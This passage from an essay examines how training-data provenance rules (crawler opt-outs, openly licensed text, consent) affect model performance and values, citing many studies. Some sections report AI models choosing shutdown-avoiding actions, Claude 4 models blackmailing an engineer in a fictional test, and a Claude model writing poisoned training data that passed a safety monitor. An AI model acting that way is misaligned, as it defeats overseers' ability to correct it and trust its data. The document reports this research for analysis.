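Developers have long said that they need the whole web. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested this by training models with and without the pages of owners who had refused AI crawlers. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and removed every document from sites whose robots.txt file barred any of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025. The filter applied current refusals to old pages, so it removed text that Common Crawl had collected before the owner objected. This took out 8% of the tokens, mostly from news, science and health sites. The researchers then compared the models' scores:

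compliance gap = score with all pages − score without the refused pages

Both models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Across ten standard benchmarks, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the compliant one averaged 42.8. Fan and colleagues trained a third model after also removing 1,158 news publishers, which accounted for another 4% of the tokens. It did about as well as the other two.

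These models were too weak for the benchmarks to show much. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four possible answers, both scored 32.0%, when guessing would get 25%. On a test of common sense with five options, they scored 20.8% and 20.2%, about the same as guessing. The compliant model leads only because of WinoGrande, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2; without that test, it would be 0.3 points behind. The experiment is best read as finding no general loss in performance from compliance at this size. Compliance might still reduce the performance of a larger model, which can learn more from rare pages.

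Two other results suggest that it would. The compliant model was noticeably worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements that people had written to fool language models. In a further experiment, the researchers took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without the refused medical pages. Adding those pages raised its score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a set of health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding refused news or science pages instead changed these scores by about one point or less. In the same comparison on a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, the medical pages made no clear difference, which fits the idea that better-trained models lose more when refused pages are left out.

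A gap in a model's medical knowledge mostly hurts patients, although the refused pages came from large publishers, not from forums like the thyroid patient's. But a loss of two points on a benchmark is small, and a developer could try to recover it by paying the publishers.

Compliance also brought a benefit. Fan and colleagues gave the models the openings of 12,800 *New York Times* articles and measured how much of the original wording they reproduced. The compliant model's longest matching passages were about 8% shorter on average. Its score on factual questions about the articles was also lower, at 27.5 compared with 28.9.

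The memorisation did not disappear, partly because copies of the articles remained in the data. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a *Times* article. After the researchers removed the newspaper's own site, 0.267% still did, largely because other sites had republished its text. A refusal attached to a website thus missed about three quarters of the overlapping documents. It would also miss copies of the thyroid patient's story on other sites, and she has no legal department to look for them. Software that compares texts could find many copies, but a developer would still have to apply the original site's refusal to every match.

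Honouring refusals is easier than using only openly licensed text, since most owners have refused nothing. In June 2025, researchers released the Common Pile, which contains eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes two seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, trained on one and two trillion tokens of this text. It reports that they performed competitively with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result shows that such text was enough for a respectable model by that year's standards, but not that it would be enough for the best models of 2026.

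Apertus is the largest of these efforts. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and several of Fan's co-authors worked on it. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens and, as in Fan's experiment, applied owners' refusals retroactively. Its developers describe it as close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. Apertus shows that a compliant 70-billion-parameter model is feasible, but no one trained a second model of that size with the refused pages included, so the effect of excluding them on its performance is unknown.

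The two standards can conflict. Contributors to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, publish under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial reuse with credit, so the Common Pile includes their answers. Fan and colleagues removed them because the company that runs the network had refused AI crawlers. Removing them disregarded the wishes of any programmer who wanted her answers to spread as widely as possible.

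### Who pays

Opt-outs can burden some developers heavily even if their average effect is small. When owners refuse crawlers and then sell access, as Reddit does, a rich company can buy text that a university laboratory has to do without. Fan's medical result suggests that the harm would be greatest in subjects where a few publishers hold much of the best text. A start-up building a chatbot for patients might end up with a worse product because it can't afford a licence.

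One reply is that people who produce expensive material are entitled to charge for it, and that every industry has costs that large firms bear more easily. Legislators could limit large firms' advantage by requiring publishers to license on equal terms or by funding a shared library of medical text. Another reply, suggested by contextual integrity, is that if the members of a patient forum hold that nobody may take their stories elsewhere, the forum's owner should not sell them to any developer, rich or poor.

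Refusals also favour companies that scraped early. A developer with a private copy of the web from 2022 can keep using pages that a newcomer may no longer fetch, and neither robots.txt nor the IETF's draft calls for it to stop. Newcomers can still use Common Crawl's old archives, which reduces the advantage, except for material that Common Crawl never collected. Developers could remove the advantage by applying refusals retroactively, as the makers of Apertus did. But if only conscientious developers do so, they will compete against rivals who kept everything, which is a good argument for either making retroactive refusals compulsory or dropping them.

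A retroactive rule has its own drawback, because the person who controls a domain today may not have run it when people wrote there. A company that buys an old hobby forum could withdraw twenty years of posts whose authors were happy to share them, then offer those posts for sale.

Researchers and archivists have the strongest complaint, because site owners often block them to stop someone else. Among sites that barred at least one of the organisations compared in the Data Provenance Initiative's audit, 83.4% barred Common Crawl and 32.3% barred the Internet Archive. Researchers have reportedly cited Common Crawl in more than 10,000 articles, many unrelated to AI. Longpre and colleagues call academic and non-commercial users "secondary victims" of a conflict mainly between creators and companies.

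The owners aren't being unreasonable, however, because anyone can use Common Crawl's files. An owner who lets Common Crawl in for the sake of linguists also lets in every AI company. Better signals would help only if archives passed them on. Common Crawl could store each site's preferences next to its pages and require anyone who downloads the pages to comply. Longpre and colleagues would also like owners to be able to allow only non-commercial AI, or only AI that credits its sources. The IETF's draft has neither option, though it lets others propose new categories later.

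Shutting out archives would eventually damage provenance records. Longpre and colleagues could reconstruct eight years of refusals only because the Internet Archive had kept old robots.txt files. Fan and colleagues used the same collection to date the refusals of the sites that lost the most pages to their filter. They had to leave out the *Guardian* because they could not access its pages through the Archive's interface. If more publishers' pages become unavailable in this way, a forum member who wants to prove that her site had refused AI training on the day a crawler copied it will have to rely on the crawler's owner for the evidence.

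## How provenance rules change the values a model learns

A developer who honours a site's opt-out from AI training loses both the facts on that site and the attitudes of the people who wrote there. People ask chatbots about illness, politics and what to tell their employers, so it matters whose attitudes the models learn. A provenance rule, such as one requiring developers to honour opt-outs or use only openly licensed text, could change a model's values in four steps.

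| Step | What might happen with the thyroid forum | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rule removes some sources | The owner refuses AI training, and the developer leaves the threads out | Strong |
| The mix of voices shifts | Doctors, journalists and drug companies supply more of the remaining text about the disorder | Moderate for consent and quality filters, thin for crawler opt-outs |
| Pretraining picks up different attitudes | The model describes patients more as cases and less as people with advice to give | Good for text added or removed on purpose, missing for refused sites |
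| Later training keeps or overrides them | Fine-tuning leaves that tone alone or corrects it | Mixed |

No study seems to have tested the whole chain from provenance rules to a model's values. Fan and colleagues trained models with and without refused pages, which would have suited such a test, but they compared the models' knowledge and memorisation, not their attitudes. The evidence for each step comes from separate studies, most of which were not about provenance.

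### Whose text goes missing

Site owners' refusals remove more text from news, science and health sites than from others. Because owners decide for everyone who writes on their sites, this difference doesn't show which people's writing is missing from the training data.

Developers were also favouring some voices over others long before owners began to refuse. OpenAI filtered the web text for GPT-3, its 2020 model, with a classifier that scored each page for quality. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt that filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl, then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Among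 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words like "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes.

These figures are out of date because developers now use other classifiers, and the schools were not a random sample, since they all used the same website template. The figures still show that provenance rules change a mix of training data that was never neutral. For example, GPT-3's training data might have lacked a short post in which a thyroid patient wrote "I cried all week", even though nobody had refused permission to use it.

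Different provenance rules could push the mix in opposite directions. Honouring refusals removes a lot of professional news, which the old filter favoured. In the open copy of the Reddit-linked pages that Gururangan and colleagues examined, 1% of sites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the *Guardian* headed the list. A stricter rule that allowed only openly licensed text would give Wikipedia a larger share. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors have a persistent gender imbalance, that few of them come from rural areas, and that an Anglo-American perspective dominates the English edition. A developer who adopted that rule to respect writers' wishes would also be choosing a fairly narrow group of writers.

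### Who says yes when asked

Asking each writer for consent, instead of each site owner, would produce a different selection of text. Medical researchers call this problem consent bias. Patients who agree to join a study can differ from those who don't, so the study can mislead doctors about other patients.

*Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviews 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records to see how the method of asking affects whether people agree. Only one study compared opt-in and opt-out directly. Researchers in South Australia randomly divided 1,129 mothers into two groups and asked to link their children's vaccination and hospital records. In the opt-in group, where mothers had to reply to agree, 21% did, while 95.6% stayed in the opt-out group, where silence counted as agreement. Mothers with a university education were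 over three times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16, and the highest earners were twice as likely as the lowest. In the opt-out group, neither education nor income made a significant difference.

The consent rate matters so much because of a simple formula for the resulting error:

bias = (1 − c) × (m₁ − m₀)

Here c is the share of people who agree, m₁ is their average on some attitude, and m₀ is the average among everyone else. Suppose forum members who agree to AI training rate their trust in doctors at 70 out of 100 on average, and the others rate it at 50. If 21% agree, the posts a developer may use overstate members' average trust by 0.79 × 20, or about 16 points. If 95.6% agree, the error is less than one point. People who opt out may hold stronger views than people who fail to opt in, but the gap between the two averages would have to be about 18 times as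 wide under opt-out as under opt-in for the errors to be equal.

The missing people can also be the ones whose experience matters most. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry that asked patients to opt in, 13% of patients without recorded consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3% of those who consented. Some may never have received the form, perhaps because they were too ill. A chatbot trained only on posts from patients who consented might likewise make a disease sound milder than it is.

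This literature is good evidence that asking for consent changes who is included, but weak evidence about who would be missing from AI training data. Only seven of the studies compared the two groups with adequate statistics, and their results conflicted on whether older people consent more or less. Letting a hospital's researchers read a medical record is also very different from letting a company train on a blog, and the graduates who readily shared their records might be the most likely to refuse AI training.

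### From text to attitudes

The best experiment on whether pretraining text changes a model's behavior concerns text about AI. The web is full of science fiction and safety research about machines that deceive or escape their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this writing makes models misaligned, meaning inclined to act against the intentions of the people who build and use them.

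The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included higher-quality material. One model trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, in which the misaligned action would help the AI, for example by preventing its shutdown. They had based the added documents on some of these scenarios and held out the rest.

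| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios behind the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model most closely resembles what a provenance rule would produce, because it shows the effect of removal alone. Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, slightly more than the 8% of tokens that Fan and colleagues removed to honour refusals. Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But the filter removed nearly everything on one topic, whereas honouring refusals removes some of the text on many topics. Honouring refusals would probably change any single attitude much less, unless nearly everyone who holds it writes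 on sites that refuse.

Training each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world. Still, the differences are large, and because the researchers controlled what went into the data, the results are much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of existing models.

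Political opinions are closer to what crawler opt-outs might change, but the evidence on them is weaker. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) sampled the training data of three open models (Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). Every dataset had between 1.66 and 6.29 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The paper also compared each dataset's stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting advice websites. The stances of data and model had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

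That figure is less decisive than it sounds because it rests on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets also have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would match a dataset it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues accept that their results don't establish causation.

Their comparison of the datasets may be more useful for judging provenance rules. Developers had collected and cleaned the data in different ways, yet the overall stance on each policy was the same in every dataset. A rule would probably have to remove a great deal of text, or choose it very selectively, to reverse a model's political leanings. It could more easily change their strength, since the strength of the datasets' stances on economic and foreign policy differed significantly.

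### What later training keeps

After pretraining, developers train a model further on sample conversations and on judgements about which answers are better. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this later training usually builds on what pretraining taught the model about values, rather than erasing it. The paper looks inside models for the five kinds of moral concern described by moral foundations theory, a psychological theory, including care, fairness and loyalty. It finds that models already represent all five separately after pretraining, and that later training strengthens or weakens these representations without creating them. But a model can distinguish loyalty from fairness without favouring either, so this doesn't show whose moral views survive later training.

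Tice and colleagues gave their four models the same later training and tested them again, this time with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the scenarios the added documents were based on, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The benefit of those documents had lasted, but the harm from documents about badly behaved AI had not, since the model trained on them now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has been trained on many examples of it. If so, a developer can't assume that a group's prejudices in the pretraining data will appear in the finished chatbot, or that removing them will improve it.

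The effects of smaller interventions can disappear. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 machine-written documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on similar material in question-and-answer form. It lost this advantage after training on 5,000 samples of unrelated conversation. Tice and colleagues had added roughly a thousand times as much text, which may explain why their effect lasted.

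Anthropic's experience suggests that pretraining matters most in situations that later training didn't cover. In a fictional test, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly attribute this to the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats rather than tasks where the model acts through software tools. They argue that in the unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what its pretraining text implied about AI characters. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements also persisted through reinforcement learning,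 a later stage that rewards good answers.

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the attitudes in pretraining text matter most on subjects that later training neglects. Developers pay close attention to blackmail and elections but are much less likely to check how a model describes people with a rare thyroid disorder. Removing those people's own accounts from the pretraining text could therefore affect the model's answers for longer.

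Later training also brings imbalances of its own. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on mixtures of those answers, from 0% to 100% for one group in steps of ten. They then counted the questions on which a model matched the first group's majority (n₁) and the second's (n₂):

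agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means the model's answers favor neither group. If 70% of the training examples reflect Democrats' answers and the model scores 0.85, training has exaggerated the imbalance by 0.15. Liu and colleagues tried five sequences of training methods, and all five exaggerated the imbalance on questions the training examples covered. On other questions, the models' answers shifted in the same direction, but less. Having a model reason before answering reduced the exaggeration.

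A provenance rule that slightly reduced the number of one group's opinions in the fine-tuning data could therefore have a larger effect on the chatbot's answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the same happens in pretraining, where opinions are scattered among billions of pages on other subjects.

### The privacy norms that models express

Models also pick up views about privacy, so a rule meant to protect informational norms could change what models say about those norms. In *LLM-CI*, Shvartzshnaider, Duddu and Lacalamita (2024) built a tool to measure these views with vignettes that specify all five parameters of an information flow. They gave ten models 6,912 vignettes about smart devices and 1,800 about devices that collect children's data, and asked how acceptable each flow was. Because rewording a question can change a model's answer, they worded each question several ways and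 kept only the answers that most wordings produced.

The models often disagreed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-4o mini, the most closely matched pair, gave the same answer to 36% of the vignettes in the first set and 62% in the second. Llama was stricter, rating most flows from a fitness tracker "somewhat unacceptable" unless the owner had consented. The versions of Tulu 2, an open model, all agreed on only 241 vignettes in the first set and five in the second.

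Shvartzshnaider and colleagues suspect that training data explains some of these differences but can't check, because they don't know exactly what the models trained on. Their results also point to other causes, such as quantisation, which saves memory by storing a finished model's parameters less precisely and involves no new training text. The smaller Tulu model rated it strongly acceptable for a child's smartwatch to send an emergency contact to the manufacturer with the owner's verified consent, but the quantised version rated the same flow strongly unacceptable. If a developer removed patient forums from the training data and the new model gave different answers about medical privacy, one comparison would not be enough to show that the removal caused the change.

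It is also hard to say which answers are correct. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, define a model's error as the average distance between its ratings and the expected ones:

Δ = E[D(A, T)]

Here A is the model's rating of a flow, T is the expected rating, D is the distance between them, and E is the average over all flows. When the researchers took T from a survey on 98 scenarios, most models' ratings differed from the survey's on a large share of the scenarios. But preferences aren't norms, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu warn, so a model with no error by this measure may be agreeing with people who are wrong or whom the information isn't about.

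### Data that passes screening

Developers also have a safety reason to keep provenance records. They screen training data for harmful content, and Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested how well such screening protects a model. They told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, which could practise against the monitor, and Anthropic also relies on other defences. Even so, inspecting a passage's content won't always reveal what a model will learn from it.

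The source of training data can matter even when its content looks harmless. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For both traits, the paper identified small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts from the training data did not. Presumably the original teacher's remaining answers still passed the trait on, and the new teacher's answers counteracted it.

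A record of who or what produced each batch of data would help engineers trace such a problem and reject batches that nobody can account for. It wouldn't stop an attacker who had hacked a trusted site or forged the record. Respecting refusals requires a separate record, though one database could store both, because a developer can know who wrote a text without knowing whether they object to its use. The two aims can also conflict, since a developer who used only sources it could vouch for would favour newspapers and universities over pseudonymous patients, who can't prove who they are without giving up the protection of a pseudonym.

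### When a community refuses

When a community refuses to let its writing be used for training, a developer loses what members say about themselves but keeps what everyone else says about them. If every forum for people with the thyroid disorder opted out, models would still learn about them from drug leaflets, human resources manuals and jokes about moody colleagues. A tribe with the Havasupai's experience might well refuse AI training, and models would then learn about it from outsiders, including the researchers it had fallen out with. Respecting a refusal can therefore harm the people who refused, but ignoring it would repeat the wrong of using people's information without their consent.

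A developer could negotiate with the community about what to include. The thyroid forum's members might allow training on threads about side effects, with names and towns removed, but not on the bereavement threads. A modest amount of text might be enough to affect what the model learns. When Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, only slightly more than the 13.2% when they added such documents throughout. But the late addition came to 500 million tokens, far more than most forums contain, and the researchers had designed every document to teach the same lesson.

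Negotiation is also subject to consent bias, meaning that the people who agree may not represent the whole forum. The way a developer asks may reduce this bias. In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues reviewed, 56.5% of people agreed when asked by post and 85.5% when asked aloud, though the studies differed in other ways too. Someone also has to speak for the forum. If a majority vote binds everyone, the developer will train on the posts of people who said no, but if each member can withdraw, those who remain may be unrepresentative. Letting individuals withdraw seems better on a health forum, because a biased sample is easier to correct than a breach of someone's confidence.

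A developer could also leave the refused pages out and correct the model in later training. Liu and colleagues showed that this can work for a known imbalance. They gave versions of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, then applied a second round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers. When the new examples were roughly balanced, every version returned to an even balance. Other methods were less reliable. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to correct a strong leaning. Some sequences that included reinforcement learning did not restore the balance with any mixture. A developer would therefore need to choose both the training method and the data carefully.

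The developer would also need to know what the missing people think. Liu and colleagues could use national surveys, whose respondents had chosen to answer, and a developer could also survey thyroid patients. Their answers might teach a model to speak of them with more respect, but would be a poor substitute for the forum's practical knowledge, because a survey covers only what its designers thought to ask. Liu and colleagues also used each group's majority answer, which hides disagreement among its members, and an argument between two patients about whether to change their dose may be the most useful thing on the forum. Developers could instead generate posts from imaginary patients, but outsiders' guesses would replace the words that real patients had declined to share.

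Sometimes a developer should accept the loss when a site refuses to let its posts be used for training. A right to refuse means little if developers honour it only when they can do without the data. The loss will often be small, since one forum's absence changes little if similar forums remain. It becomes serious when nearly everyone with a particular experience, such as living with a certain disorder, writes on sites that refuse. Newly diagnosed patients are then among those harmed most, since they may get worse answers despite having had no part in the decision. A developer can reduce that harm without training on the posts. If its chatbot has learned little from people with the disorder, the chatbot can tell users so and, if the forum's owner agrees, link them to the forum.
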